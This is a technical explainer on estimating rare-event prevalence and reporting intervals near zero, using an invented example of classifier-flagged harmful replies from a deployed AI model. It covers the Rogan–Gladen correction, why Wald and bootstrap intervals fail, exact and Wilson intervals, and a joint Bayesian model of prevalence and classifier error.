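# Bayesian estimation of prevalence near zero, and the intervals reported for it

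## What is estimated, and from which data

Prevalence is the share of a population that has some property, such as the share of a county's residents who carry antibodies to a virus or the share of a chatbot's replies that are harmful. Epidemiologists have estimated it for decades, and machine-learning researchers call the same problem quantification. Classifying a single case correctly is usually expensive because it takes a laboratory reference test or an expert's time. Investigators therefore run a cheaper, less accurate test on many cases and estimate the prevalence from its results. This is difficult when the property is rare, because the cheaper test's false positives can outnumber the true cases it finds.

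Bayesian analysis is one way to estimate prevalence from test results. It starts with a probability distribution for the prevalence, updates that distribution using the data, and produces an interval that contains the prevalence with a stated probability. Near zero, how far the interval can be trusted depends a good deal on the starting distribution and on how well the test's error rates are known.

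### Prevalence, flags and errors

The cases are conversations with a deployed AI model, and a conversation is a failure if an expert who read it would judge that the model gave a harmful reply. The prevalence, π, is the true share of failures in the population, so the population must be defined first. In *Estimating the prevalence of rare events*, which describes how Google measures rule-breaking videos on YouTube, Liu explains that prevalence among uploads gives every video equal weight, while prevalence among views weights each video by how much people watch it. The two can differ widely. Liu also assumes that human raters never err, and we likewise treat the expert's label as the truth.

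The classifier is a program that sorts conversations into failures, which it flags, and non-failures. The flagged rate, q, is the share of conversations it flags, rightly or wrongly. Its sensitivity, Se, is the probability that it flags a true failure. Its specificity, Sp, is the probability that it does not flag a non-failure, and its false-positive rate, f = 1 − Sp, is the probability that it flags one.

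A flag can arise in two ways. Either the conversation is a failure (probability π) and the classifier catches it (probability Se), or the conversation is harmless (probability 1 − π) and the classifier flags it anyway (probability f). Adding the two routes gives

q = π·Se + (1 − π)·f.

Collecting the terms in π turns this into q = f + π·(Se − f), and solving for π gives the corrected estimate:

π = (q − f) / (Se − f).

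The false-positive rate, f, is the flagged rate that would appear if there were no failures. The numerator is the observed flagged rate minus f, and the denominator is how far the flagged rate would rise above f if every case were a failure. Epidemiologists call the formula the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978), in which Rogan and Gladen showed that the frequency of positive tests is a bad estimate of prevalence and gave the adjustment. In machine learning it is called adjusted classify-and-count, and Tasche's *Confidence intervals for class prevalences under prior probability shift* (2019) cites a version from 1966. The formula is undefined when Se equals f. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, by Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, explains that a test that is as likely to come up positive for the healthy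 as for the sick returns the same flagged rate whatever the prevalence.

In an invented example, a company runs a classifier on 100,000 conversations with a deployed model, and the classifier flags 120. To estimate the classifier's error rates, the company also runs it on conversations whose true labels are known.

| Data | Cases | Flagged | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment sample | 100,000 | 120 | q = 0.0012 |
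| Known failures | 200 | 180 | Se = 0.90 |
| Known non-failures | 2,000 | 2 | f = 0.001 |

The corrected estimate is (0.0012 − 0.001) / (0.90 − 0.001) ≈ 0.00022, or about 22 failures per 100,000 conversations. A false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000 should produce about 100 of the 120 flags in that many conversations, which leaves about 20 true ones. Since the classifier catches 90% of failures, it must have missed about two more.

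If the classifier had flagged 90 conversations instead of 120, the same arithmetic would give −11 per 100,000. Gelman and Carpenter (2020), in *Bayesian analysis of tests with unknown specificity and sensitivity*, call an estimate of this kind "meaninglessly negative". The estimate is negative whenever the flagged rate is below the estimated false-positive rate, which can happen by chance. If there were no failures and f were exactly 0.001, the number of flags would vary from sample to sample with a standard deviation of about 10, so 90 would be an ordinary result.

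*Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an LLM judge (a language model that grades another system's output) that monitored a transaction agent in production and flagged nothing in the main batch. With no flags, the correction has no signal to scale up, but a large sample can still limit the plausible prevalence if the judge's sensitivity is known. At a sensitivity of 0.2, roughly the paper's figure for its judge, a prevalence of 100 per 100,000 would produce about 20 true flags in 100,000 conversations, so finding no flags in a sample that large would all but rule it out. The paper's conclusion that a near-zero flagged rate is uninformative about prevalence is therefore too strong as a general rule. It is safer for a small batch, or for a judge whose sensitivity nobody has measured on the same unit of analysis, which was the paper's situation.

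### Three kinds of data

The most direct evidence is a random sample labeled by experts. It needs no correction, because the share of failures in it is an unbiased estimate of π, but it must be very large when failures are rare. Liu estimates that a relative error of no more than 20% takes roughly 100 positive labels, which fits the usual rule that a count of k has a relative standard error of about 1/√k. At 22 failures per 100,000, finding 100 of them would mean reading about 450,000 conversations. A sample of 1,000 would contain no failures about 80% of the time, and Liu says that uniform samples for YouTube's rarer policies more often than not contain no violations.

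A calibration set consists of cases with known true labels, used to estimate sensitivity and specificity. Its mix of classes need not match the population's, so the company in the example can gather its 200 failures wherever it finds them, and the 200-to-2,000 ratio gives no information about π. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, work out how to split a fixed labelling budget between the two classes. An unequal split usually gives the shortest interval, and the best split shifts towards non-failures as flags become rarer.

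The deployment sample consists of cases from the population of interest that the classifier has processed but experts mostly have not reviewed. It is inexpensive to collect and can be very large. But it informs π only through the flagged-rate equation, so enlarging it does not reduce the uncertainty about Se and f.

Edwards and colleagues work through a small example with both an unlabelled sample and a calibration set. The unlabelled sample is 225 pregnant women in an East African health study who took a rapid HIV test, of whom 12 (5.3%) tested positive. The calibration set comes from a separate validation study that compared the rapid test with a laboratory reference. The rapid test was positive for 208 of 221 women with HIV and negative for 31 of 32 without. Correcting for these error rates gives an estimated prevalence of 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. About four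 fifths of the variance comes from having only 32 uninfected women in the validation study.

### Stable error rates

The corrected estimate uses q from deployment and Se and f from the calibration set. It is right only if the classifier has the same sensitivity and specificity in both. This is the assumption of stable error rates; Edwards and colleagues call such error rates "transportable" to the main study.

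A common justification for assuming stable error rates is label shift, which *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) defines as a change in how frequent each class is while the cases within each class keep the same distribution. In the paper's motivating example, diseases cause symptoms, so an outbreak changes how many people are ill without changing what the illness looks like. Under label shift, any fixed classifier keeps its error rates because only the proportions of failures and non-failures change. The formula requires only stable error rates, which is a weaker condition than label shift.

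The share of flags that are correct cannot be carried over from the calibration set to deployment, because it depends on how common failures are. In the calibration set, 180 of the classifier's 182 flags were correct, or 99%. In deployment, by the corrected estimate, about 20 of 120 flags are correct, or 17%. The classifier is the same, but failures are rarer. Lee and colleagues compare several estimators under this kind of shift, including the one in prediction-powered inference, a popular method that adds the average gap between true label and classifier output in the labelled data to the classifier's raw score. They simulated test data with a true rate of 0.5 and calibration data with rates from 0.25 to 0.75, and only the corrected estimate stayed unbiased. The simulation also kept the judge's error rates fixed, so it does not show how often that holds for real judges.

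Sensitivity and specificity measured on a calibration set may not hold for the data to which they are applied. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of points from different reviewers of a paper were similar. The calibration set had 164 pairs (sensitivity 61 of 70, specificity 91 of 94), and the paper lists among its limitations the assumption that these rates hold over all 65,704 pairs. Gelman and Carpenter report that the results of 13 specificity studies of one antibody test were not consistent with a single constant rate. Liu raises the possibility that people who break the rules learn to upload videos that are harder for the classifier to detect.

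If sensitivity in deployment were 0.45 instead of 0.90, the estimate in the example would double to about 45 per 100,000. If the false-positive rate were 0.0012 instead of 0.001, the estimate would be zero. A calibration set of 2,000 non-failures is too small to distinguish those two false-positive rates, because the expected numbers of flags are 2.4 and 2.0.

### Prior, posterior and the Beta rule

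A Bayesian analysis starts from a prior, a probability distribution that describes how plausible each value of the unknown quantity is before seeing the data. The prior is multiplied by the likelihood, which is the probability of the observed data under each possible value. Rescaling the product so that it totals one gives the posterior, the distribution after seeing the data.

The Beta distribution is the convenient prior for a proportion such as π. Beta(a, b) is defined from 0 to 1, with density proportional to π^(a−1)·(1−π)^(b−1) and mean a/(a + b). If experts label n random cases and find k failures, the likelihood is proportional to π^k·(1−π)^(n−k). Multiplying the prior by this likelihood gives the same form with the exponents added, so the posterior is Beta(a + k, b + n − k). StatProofBook gives a full proof. In effect, the prior adds a + b imaginary cases to the real ones, a of them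 failures. The two standard weak choices are the uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), which treats all prevalences from 0 to 1 as equally plausible, and the Jeffreys prior, Beta(½, ½), which puts more weight near 0 and 1.

If experts read 1,000 random conversations and find no failures, a uniform prior gives a Beta(1, 1001) posterior for the failure rate. Its mean is 1/1002, or about 100 per 100,000, which is above zero only because the prior contributes one imaginary failure.

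The rule also applies to error rates. With a uniform prior on the false positive rate f, 2 flags among 2,000 known non-failures give Beta(3, 1999), whose middle 95% runs from about 31 to 361 per 100,000. The flagged rate in deployment, 120 per 100,000, is well inside this range, so the calibration data are compatible with every flag being false. The rule cannot update π directly from the deployment flags, because they mix true and false positives in unknown proportion. Updating π from them requires a joint model of prevalence and error rates.

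### Two kinds of interval, and coverage

The percentage attached to a confidence interval describes the procedure that produces it. In *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals*, Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues (2015) give the standard definition of a 95% procedure as one whose intervals contain the true value in 95% of repeated samples, whatever the true value is. This does not imply that a particular computed interval has a 95% chance of containing the true value. They illustrate this with a deliberately silly 50% procedure for a mean, which takes two observations and reports the whole number line if the first is larger, and an empty interval otherwise. The interval contains the mean in half of repeated samples, but anyone who sees a particular interval knows for certain whether it contains the mean.

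A 95% credible interval is a range that contains 95% of the posterior probability, so the value lies inside it with probability 95% if one accepts the model and the prior. A single posterior has many such ranges. After no failures in 1,000 under a uniform prior, the central interval, which cuts 2.5% from each end, runs from 2.5 to 368 per 100,000. It excludes zero even though there were no failures. The shortest interval runs from 0 to 299 per 100,000. Gelman and Carpenter use the shortest interval in their analysis, where the posterior is also bounded at zero.

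A 95% confidence interval can often be read as a 95% credible interval without practical harm. Stephens (2023), in *The Bayesian lens and Bayesian blinkers*, recalls the statistician Leonard Savage's argument that, for a measurement with normal error, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors is very nearly a 95% credible interval if the prior is almost flat around the measurement. Stephens adds that a flat prior is hard to defend when there is reason to think in advance that the value is very close to zero. With rare failures, there nearly always is such a reason.

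Coverage is the share of repeated samples in which an interval contains the true value, and undercoverage is coverage below the stated level. The idea comes from confidence intervals, but one can also test credible intervals this way by fixing a true prevalence, simulating many data sets from it and counting how often the interval contains it. Averaged over true values drawn from the prior, a 95% credible interval has 95% coverage, but at any one value its coverage may be well above or below that. Good coverage averaged over the whole range from 0 to 1 therefore does not imply good coverage for prevalences near 20 per 100,000.

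### What counts as near zero

Prevalence is "near zero" when two conditions hold together, rather than when it falls below a fixed threshold. The labelled random sample is expected to contain few or no true failures (n·π is small), and the prevalence is comparable to the classifier's false-positive rate or below it, so a large part of the flags, perhaps nearly all, are false. The first condition leaves the experts few failures to count, and the second makes prevalence hard to estimate from the deployment sample, however large it is. If only one condition holds, the other source of data can often compensate. With a false-positive rate of one in a million, for instance, almost all of the 120 flags in the example would be genuine. The same two conditions also cause the simple intervals that most software reports to fail.

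The example meets both conditions. An expert sample of 1,000 conversations would contain 0.2 failures on average, and the estimated prevalence is less than a quarter of the false-positive rate. The HIV survey also meets them, although few people would call its prevalence of 2.4% negligible. A sample of 225 women would include about five with the virus, and the rapid test's false-positive rate was about 3%, based on 1 error in 32.

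## Why normal-approximation and bootstrap intervals fail near zero

The simplest way to measure a prevalence uses no classifier. Experts label a random sample of n conversations, find k failures and report the share p = k/n. Most textbooks and software then attach an interval that relies on the normal approximation. Over many repeated samples, the share of failures varies around the true prevalence π in a roughly bell-shaped way, with a standard deviation of √(π(1 − π)/n). Nobody knows π, so the formula uses p in its place, and the 95% interval is

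p ± 1.96·√(p(1 − p)/n).

The normal-approximation interval is also called the Wald interval. If the experts find no failures, the estimated prevalence p and its standard error are both zero, so the interval runs from 0 to 0 whether they read ten conversations or ten million.

### Coverage when the sample holds about one failure

This loss of coverage can be calculated exactly. The number of failures k follows a binomial distribution, so the coverage is the total probability of the values of k whose intervals contain π. The table gives the results for n = 1,000 and π = 0.1%, where a sample contains one failure on average. It also includes an interval from the bootstrap, a resampling method explained below.

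| Failures found | Probability | Wald interval | Percentile bootstrap interval | Contains 0.1%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36.8% | 0 to 0 | 0 to 0 | No |
| 1 | 36.8% | −0.10% to 0.30% | 0 to 0.3% | Yes |
| 2 | 18.4% | −0.08% to 0.48% | 0 to 0.5% | Yes |
| 3 | 6.1% | −0.04% to 0.64% | 0 to 0.7% | Yes |
| 4 | 1.5% | 0.01% to 0.79% | 0.1% to 0.8% | Yes |
| 5 | 0.3% | 0.06% to 0.94% | 0.1% to 1.0% | Yes |
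| 6 or more | 0.06% | starts at 0.12% or higher | starts at 0.2% or higher | No |

When the true failure rate is 0.1%, a sample of 1,000 has no failures with probability 0.999^1000, or 36.8%, and the interval misses the true rate in all of those samples. It also misses in the rare samples with six or more failures, so the nominal 95% interval has a coverage of 63.2%. Nearly all the misses are too low, because the interval contains only zero when the sample has no failures.

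The Wald interval's coverage is worse at lower prevalences. At 22 failures per 100,000, as in the earlier example, it covers the true value only about 20% of the time, because about four samples in five contain no failures. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, point out that for any fixed sample size, coverage approaches zero as the true proportion approaches zero.

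### Why resampling does not help

The bootstrap, which Efron introduced in 1979, estimates how much a statistic varies from sample to sample without assuming a bell curve. *Bootstrap Methods in Econometrics* (Horowitz, 2018) describes it as treating the data as if they were the population. The analyst draws n cases at random from the sample, putting each back before drawing the next, and calculates the statistic on the new sample. After several thousand repetitions, the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the results give the percentile bootstrap interval.

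In a sample of n cases with k failures, each bootstrap draw picks a failure with probability k/n, so the number of failures in a resample is binomial with that probability. If k is zero, no resample can contain a failure, so the interval is again 0 to 0 no matter how many resamples we draw. In the table, the percentile interval misses the true value for exactly the same counts as the Wald interval, so it also has 63.2% coverage.

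More refined versions of the bootstrap have the same problem. The BCa bootstrap adjusts which percentiles it uses to correct for bias and skew, but when all the resampled values are zero, every percentile is zero. The Bayesian bootstrap gives the observed cases random weights instead of redrawing them, and any weighted average of zeros is zero. In simulations on yes-or-no data in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), each of these methods had a lowest coverage of about 15% to 17%.

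Samples with no variation are common in tests of AI systems. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) describes tests of AI agents that operate a computer, in which the success rate was 0% for about 68% of configurations and 100% for about 32%. A Wald or bootstrap interval for a single configuration would nearly always have had zero width.

### The sample must hold at least three failures on average

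Any method that returns the interval 0 to 0 when it sees no failures must miss whenever the sample contains none and π is above zero. Its coverage is therefore at most 1 − (1 − π)^n. For this ceiling to reach 95%,

(1 − π)^n ≤ 0.05, so n·(−ln(1 − π)) ≥ ln 20 ≈ 3.0.

When π is small, −ln(1 − π) is almost equal to π, so the condition becomes n·π ≥ 3. At 22 failures per 100,000, the experts would have to read about 13,600 conversations to meet it.

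Meeting the condition does not guarantee 95% coverage. Brown and colleagues tracked the Wald interval's coverage at a true proportion of 0.5% as the sample grew. Coverage climbed slowly to 94.5% at n = 591, then fell to 79.2% at n = 592. The drop comes from samples with one failure, whose interval, measured in failures, ends at 1 + 1.96, or about 2.96. The average number of failures rises from 2.955 at n = 591 to 2.960 at n = 592, just past the end of that interval. Samples with one failure make up 15% of all samples, and they all start to miss the true value at once. Coverage recovers to 94.8% at n = 953, then drops to 85.2% at n = 954, when the interval for two failures also falls short.

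These jumps happen because k can only be a whole number, and Brown and colleagues note that every interval without added randomness has them to some degree. They are unusually large for the Wald interval. Textbooks commonly advise using it only if n·π is at least 5, or at least 10, but Brown and colleagues calculate that, however large n is, coverage can still be as low as about 87% under the first rule and 90.5% under the second. Investigators also cannot check either condition, because both depend on the unknown π.

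### Estimates cut off at zero

The bootstrap has a different weakness when the estimate comes from a classifier. The corrected estimate can be negative, as in the earlier example with 90 flags, so analysts often report zero instead. The bootstrap can misjudge how this truncated estimate varies, even when the sample contains hundreds of flags.

The standard reference is Andrews (2000), *Inconsistency of the Bootstrap when a Parameter is on the Boundary of the Parameter Space*. *Bootstrap Diagnostic Tests* (Cavaliere, Fanelli and Georgiev, 2025) restates its example, in which an investigator estimates the mean of a quantity with standard deviation 1, knowing that the mean cannot be negative. The natural estimate is the sample average, or zero if the average is negative. If the true mean is exactly zero, half of all samples have a negative average, so the estimate is zero half the time and otherwise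 varies like the right half of a bell curve.

When the true mean is zero, half of all sample averages are negative and give an estimate of zero. The bootstrap reproduces this share only if the original average was negative, because it draws new samples from a distribution centred on the estimate. If the original average was one standard error above zero, only 16% of the resampled averages are negative and become zero. If it was two standard errors above zero, 2.3% are. A larger sample does not help, because the average is still as likely to be one or two standard errors above zero. The bootstrap is therefore inconsistent, meaning that its distribution does not converge to the true one as the sample grows.

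Fang and Santos (2014) show in *Inference on Directionally Differentiable Functions* that when an estimate is normally distributed in large samples, the bootstrap is consistent for a function of that estimate if and only if the function is fully differentiable at the true value. Replacing negative estimates with zero creates a kink at zero, where the slope jumps from 0 to 1, so the condition fails there. Cavaliere and colleagues show that the bootstrap also fails when the true mean is slightly above zero, by an amount comparable to the standard error. If the true mean is positive and fixed, the problem disappears as the sample grows, because the standard error shrinks until the mean is many standard errors above zero.

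The effect on coverage depends on how the analyst turns the resamples into an interval. In the normal-mean example, the percentile interval covers a true mean of zero 97.5% of the time, because it misses only if the sample average is more than 1.96 standard errors above zero. Some software offers the "basic" bootstrap interval, which measures how far the resampled values lie from the estimate and then reverses the direction. When the estimate is zero, no resampled value can be lower, so after the reversal the interval contains no positive values. If the true mean is slightly above zero, this interval covers it only about 47.5% of the time. Andrews's result removes the general argument that bootstrap intervals are accurate in large samples, but it doesn't imply that every bootstrap interval covers too little near zero, so each kind has to be checked separately.

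The company's estimate in the earlier example is easily close enough to zero for these intervals to be unreliable. If the company resampled its deployment sample and its calibration set, about a third of the corrected estimates would be negative. That share is a useful warning sign. In the normal-mean example, the share of resamples cut off at zero equals the largest gap between the bootstrap distribution and the bell curve, and Cavaliere and colleagues build a formal test from gaps of this kind.

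Horowitz notes that Andrews described several resampling methods that work at the boundary. Subsampling, a more general alternative, draws smaller samples without replacement and is consistent under much weaker conditions than the bootstrap. Neither approach helps if a labelled sample has no failures, since a subsample of it has none either.

### A calibration set with no false positives

The two earlier problems come together in the calibration set. The counterpart of the Wald interval for the corrected estimate uses the delta method, which works out how small errors in q, f and Se affect the result. If the deployment sample has N cases and the calibration set has n₀ known non-failures and n₁ known failures, the variance is approximately

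[ q(1 − q)/N + (1 − π)²·f(1 − f)/n₀ + π²·Se(1 − Se)/n₁ ] / (Se − f)².

In the example, the company estimated f from 2 flags among 2,000 non-failures, and the middle term makes up about 98% of the variance. The standard error is about 80 per 100,000, so the interval runs from about −134 to 178 per 100,000, which is very wide but not obviously misleading.

If none of the 2,000 non-failures had been flagged, the estimate of f and the middle term would both be zero. The corrected estimate would be 0.0012 / 0.90, or 133 per 100,000, and the standard error would drop to about 13 per 100,000. The bootstrap has the same problem. *Exact Inference for Disease Prevalence Based on a Test with Unknown Specificity and Sensitivity* (Cai, Ioannidis and colleagues, 2020) describes the simplest version, in which the analyst redraws the number of correct negatives from a binomial distribution with the estimated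 specificity. If that estimate is 100%, every redraw is also 100%. Both methods would give an interval of roughly 110 to 160 per 100,000.

If the true false-positive rate is 1 in 1,000, a calibration set of 2,000 non-failures has a 13.5% chance of containing no false positives. The company would then report at least 110 failures per 100,000 when the truth might be 22. Cai and colleagues warn that the delta method and the simple bootstrap may be unreliable when specificity is close to 100% and prevalence is low, as here.

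The same mechanism probably explains most of the misses in the simulations in *Confidence Intervals for Seroprevalence* (DiCiccio, Romano and colleagues, 2021). In those simulations, based on an antibody survey in Santa Clara County, California, the delta-method interval covered the true prevalence 90.4% of the time and the percentile bootstrap interval 89.5%. The survey's calibration data had 2 false positives among 401 samples. At that rate, about 13.5% of simulated calibration sets have no false positives, and by a rough calculation around two thirds of the delta-method intervals from those sets miss. Those misses would occur in about 9% of all simulated samples, close to the delta-method interval's total miss rate of 9.6%.

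### Intervals that keep their width

The standard repair is test inversion. For each candidate value of π, the analyst tests whether the observed count would be surprising if that value were true, and the interval consists of all the values that the test does not reject. This avoids estimating a standard error from the data.

If the prevalence is π, a random sample of n cases contains no failures with probability (1 − π)^n. When no failures are found, the 95% upper bound is the largest π for which this probability is at least 5%. It solves (1 − π)^n = 0.05, which gives 0.299% for n = 1,000. Because ln 20 is very close to 3, the bound is approximately 3/n for any reasonably large n. Hanley and Lippman-Hand set out this "rule of three" for medical readers in 1983. An expert who reads 1,000 random conversations and finds no failures can therefore rule out prevalences above about 0.3%, or 300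 per 100,000, with 95% confidence.

The Clopper–Pearson interval applies the same exact binomial test in both directions and allows 2.5% error for each. After zero failures, the lower limit is zero and the upper limit solves (1 − π)^n = 0.025, which gives 0.368% for n = 1,000. This is higher than the one-sided 95% limit of 0.299% because half of the permitted error is assigned to the lower limit, which cannot be wrong when it is zero.

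Investigators should choose between a one-sided limit and a two-sided interval before seeing the data. Suppose an investigator reports the one-sided limit after zero failures and the Clopper–Pearson interval otherwise. If the true prevalence is just above 0.3%, about 5% of samples contain no failures, and their limits fall below the true value. Another 1.2% contain eight or more failures, and their intervals lie entirely above it. Coverage is therefore about 94% instead of 95%, a small but avoidable loss.

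The Wilson interval keeps the normal approximation but calculates the standard error from each candidate value of π instead of from p. It contains every π that satisfies

|p − π| ≤ 1.96·√(π(1 − π)/n).

If p is zero, squaring both sides of π ≤ 1.96·√(π(1 − π)/n) and dividing by π gives π ≤ 3.84·(1 − π)/n, so the upper limit is 3.84/(n + 3.84), or 0.383% for n = 1,000.

| Method | Interval after 0 failures in 1,000 | Coverage at π = 0.1%, n = 1,000 |
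|---|---|---|
| Wald | 0 to 0 | 63.2% |
| Percentile bootstrap | 0 to 0 | 63.2% |
| One-sided exact limit | 0 to 0.30% | 100% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 0 to 0.37% | 98.1% |
| Wilson | 0 to 0.38% | 92.0% |

The 95% Clopper–Pearson interval always has at least a 95% chance of covering the true rate, and often more. Brown and colleagues call it "wastefully conservative" and recommend the Wilson interval, or a Bayesian interval with the Jeffreys prior, for samples of 40 or fewer. For larger samples they recommend the Agresti–Coull interval, which adds about two imaginary failures and two imaginary non-failures to the data and then applies the Wald formula. After 0 failures in 1,000, the Agresti–Coull upper limit is about 0.46%.

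Their advice suits proportions that could be anywhere between 0 and 1, but it is less convincing for rare failures. The Wilson interval's coverage drops sharply when n·π is just under 0.1765, because the interval for a single failure starts at 0.1765/n. Just below that value, only the intervals from samples with no failures contain π, so coverage is 83.8%. For n = 1,000 the drop occurs at about 18 failures per 100,000, very close to the 22 in the example. At 22 per 100,000, the intervals from samples with one failure also contain π, and coverage is about 98%. Brown and colleagues remove the drop by lowering the start of the interval for a single failure to 0.051/n. An investigator who needs guaranteed coverage at one small, unknown prevalence may still prefer Clopper–Pearson, whose upper limit after zero failures is slightly lower than Wilson's.

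Transforming the scale is less useful. One common method calculates a Wald interval for the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), and converts the limits back, which keeps them between 0 and 1. But with no failures, the estimated log-odds are minus infinity, so the method gives no interval.

Test inversion also works for the corrected estimate, although it has to handle three unknown rates at once. The simplest method is what DiCiccio and colleagues call projection. It takes a Clopper–Pearson interval for each of q, f and Se, at a confidence level of about 98.3% so that all three contain the true rates at least 95% of the time, and then finds the lowest and highest prevalence that any combination of values in those intervals allows. For the company whose 2,000 non-failures produced no false positives, projection gives an interval of roughly 0 to 180 per 100,000, compared with 110 to 160 from the delta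 method and the bootstrap. The lower limit is near zero because, by the rule of three, zero false positives in 2,000 is compatible with a false-positive rate of up to 0.15%, which is more than the entire flagged rate of 0.12%.

Projection intervals are guaranteed at least 95% coverage, but they are wide: in the Santa Clara simulations they were about 46% longer than the delta method's. DiCiccio and colleagues and Cai and colleagues therefore both propose narrower versions that test each candidate prevalence directly, using the least favourable plausible values of the error rates. These versions take more computing but keep the coverage guarantee.

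### Why an equal-tailed credible interval excludes zero

Bayesian intervals do not shrink to zero width when the data contain no failures, because the prior contributes some uncertainty. But the central (equal-tailed) interval has the fault of excluding zero even then, as in the earlier example of 0 failures in 1,000.

A Beta prior spreads its probability smoothly over the range from 0 to 1 and places none on exactly zero, and so does the posterior. The lower limit of the interval, which is the value with 2.5% of the posterior below it, is therefore above zero whatever the data are. If the true prevalence is zero, every interval excludes it and the coverage is 0%.

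A prevalence of exactly zero is rarely realistic for a system with many users, but the interval also misses small prevalences above zero. With a uniform prior and n = 1,000, the lower limit is always at least 2.5 per 100,000, so the interval never covers a true prevalence below that. With the Jeffreys prior, this threshold falls to about 0.05 per 100,000.

The simplest remedy is to set the lower limit to zero when the sample contains no failures. Brown and colleagues do this when they define the Jeffreys interval, because its coverage would otherwise fall to zero near the boundary. They also find the Jeffreys upper limit too low after zero failures, and their modified version replaces it with the Clopper–Pearson limit.

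Another remedy is a one-sided interval from zero to the 95th percentile of the posterior. After 0 failures in 1,000 with a uniform prior, this interval runs from 0 to 299 per 100,000, which matches the rule of three almost exactly. The two agree because the Beta(1, 1001) posterior assigns probability (1 − π)^1001 to prevalences above π, and the rule of three comes from (1 − π)^1000. The exponents differ by the one imaginary observation that the prior adds.

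The third option is a highest-density interval, which contains the values where the posterior density is greatest. When the posterior has a single peak, this is the shortest interval described earlier. It starts at zero if the density is highest there and can start above zero if the sample contains a failure, so the analyst does not have to choose between the two forms after seeing the data. For an ordinary proportion, however, Brown and colleagues found that highest-density intervals are harder to compute and cover less well than equal-tailed ones. A highest-density interval also depends on the scale, since the shortest interval for the prevalence does not convert to the shortest interval for its logarithm.

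The fault matters more when the data come from a classifier. In a labelled sample, one failure proves that the prevalence is above zero, so a positive lower limit is reasonable, but a classifier's flags may all be false. If the company's classifier had flagged 90 conversations and the corrected estimate had been −11 per 100,000, an equal-tailed credible interval from a smooth prior would still have started above zero. That lower limit would not be evidence that the model sometimes gives harmful replies, because it would be positive even if the classifier had flagged nothing.

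## Modelling prevalence and classifier error together

A joint model estimates the prevalence and the classifier's two error rates together from all the counts. When the calibration set has no false positives, the delta method and the simple bootstrap estimate the false-positive rate as zero with no uncertainty. In a joint model, the same 2,000 unflagged non-failures make low false-positive rates more plausible than high ones, but they don't rule out rates above zero.

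### Three counts and three unknown rates

Suppose the classifier flags y of the N conversations in the deployment sample, s of the n₁ known failures and x of the n₀ known non-failures. Writing "~" for "has the distribution", the model is

y ~ Binomial(N, π·Se + (1 − π)·f)

s ~ Binomial(n₁, Se)

x ~ Binomial(n₀, f).

Only the first line, which contains the flagged-rate equation, involves the prevalence. Using the same Se and f in the first line and the other two assumes that the error rates are stable. The binomial form also assumes that conversations are independent, which would fail if, for example, one user produced most of the failures.

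Each unknown needs a prior. Gelman and Carpenter use a uniform prior from 0 to 1 for all three and call these priors placeholders, to which an analyst can add real information. With uniform priors, the joint posterior is proportional to the likelihood,

q^y·(1 − q)^(N−y) · Se^s·(1 − Se)^(n₁−s) · f^x·(1 − f)^(n₀−x), where q = π·Se + (1 − π)·f,

as long as all three rates lie between 0 and 1. Outside that range it is zero.

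The deployment flags alone cannot determine the prevalence. A flagged rate of 0.12% fits a prevalence of zero with a false-positive rate of 0.12% just as well as a prevalence of 0.133% with no false positives and a sensitivity of 0.9. The calibration counts determine how plausible each of these combinations is.

### From three unknowns to one

The company wants to know π and has no direct interest in Se or f. To get the posterior for π alone, the analyst integrates the joint posterior over the other two:

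p(π | data) ∝ ∫∫ p(data | π, Se, f)·p(π)·p(Se)·p(f) dSe df.

A computer can approximate the integral with a sum over a grid. The analyst lists candidate values for each rate, calculates the likelihood times the priors for every combination, and adds up the results that share the same π. Dividing these sums by their total makes them add to one. With 200 values for each rate there are 8 million combinations, which a laptop handles in seconds. The grid must be fine over the range of plausible values. Two hundred evenly spaced values from 0 to 1 are about half a percentage point apart, so every plausible prevalence in the example would fall between the first two.

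The calculation can be done by hand if the sensitivity is fixed at 0.9, since the calibration set determines it fairly well, and the flagged rate is fixed at exactly 0.12%. Each prevalence π then requires a false-positive rate of f = (0.0012 − 0.9π) / (1 − π), and the plausibility of π depends on how well f explains the 2 flags among 2,000 known non-failures. The results below, like all the posterior figures for the company, are calculated from the invented counts, not taken from a published study.

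| Prevalence per 100,000 | False-positive rate it requires, per 100,000 | Expected flags among 2,000 non-failures | Probability of exactly 2 flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 120 | 2.4 | 26% |
| 22 | 100 | 2.0 | 27% |
| 45 | 80 | 1.6 | 26% |
| 80 | 48 | 1.0 | 18% |
| 110 | 21 | 0.4 | 6% |
| 133 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

With uniform priors, the posterior density at each prevalence is very nearly proportional to the last column. The posterior median is about 45 per 100,000, and the central 95% interval runs from about 2 to 110. The full model also allows for sampling noise in the flagged rate and uncertainty about the sensitivity, which moves the median only to about 46 and the upper limit only to about 115.

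### Why the median is twice the corrected estimate

The corrected estimate of 22 per 100,000 fits the counts best, and the posterior peaks there. But the peak is nearly flat, since a prevalence of 0 or 45 fits almost as well, and it is close to the lower end of the possible range of 0 to 133. A uniform prior therefore gives prevalences above 22 five times as much weight as those below it. The data reduce the weight of the highest values, but about three quarters of the posterior is still above 22, so the median is higher than the peak.

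The false-positive rate f shows the same effect. The calibration set alone gives f a Beta(3, 1999) posterior, with a 57% probability that f exceeds the flagged rate of 0.12%. Prevalence would have to be negative for f to be that high, so the joint model excludes those values and rescales the remaining 43%. The deployment flags therefore lower the estimate of f, which leads the model to attribute more of the flags to true failures.

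An equal-tailed interval from a smooth prior always excludes zero, so the lower limit of 2 is not evidence that failures exist. The shortest 95% interval runs from 0 to about 100 per 100,000. It suits the data better, because a prevalence of zero fits the table almost as well as the best-fitting value.

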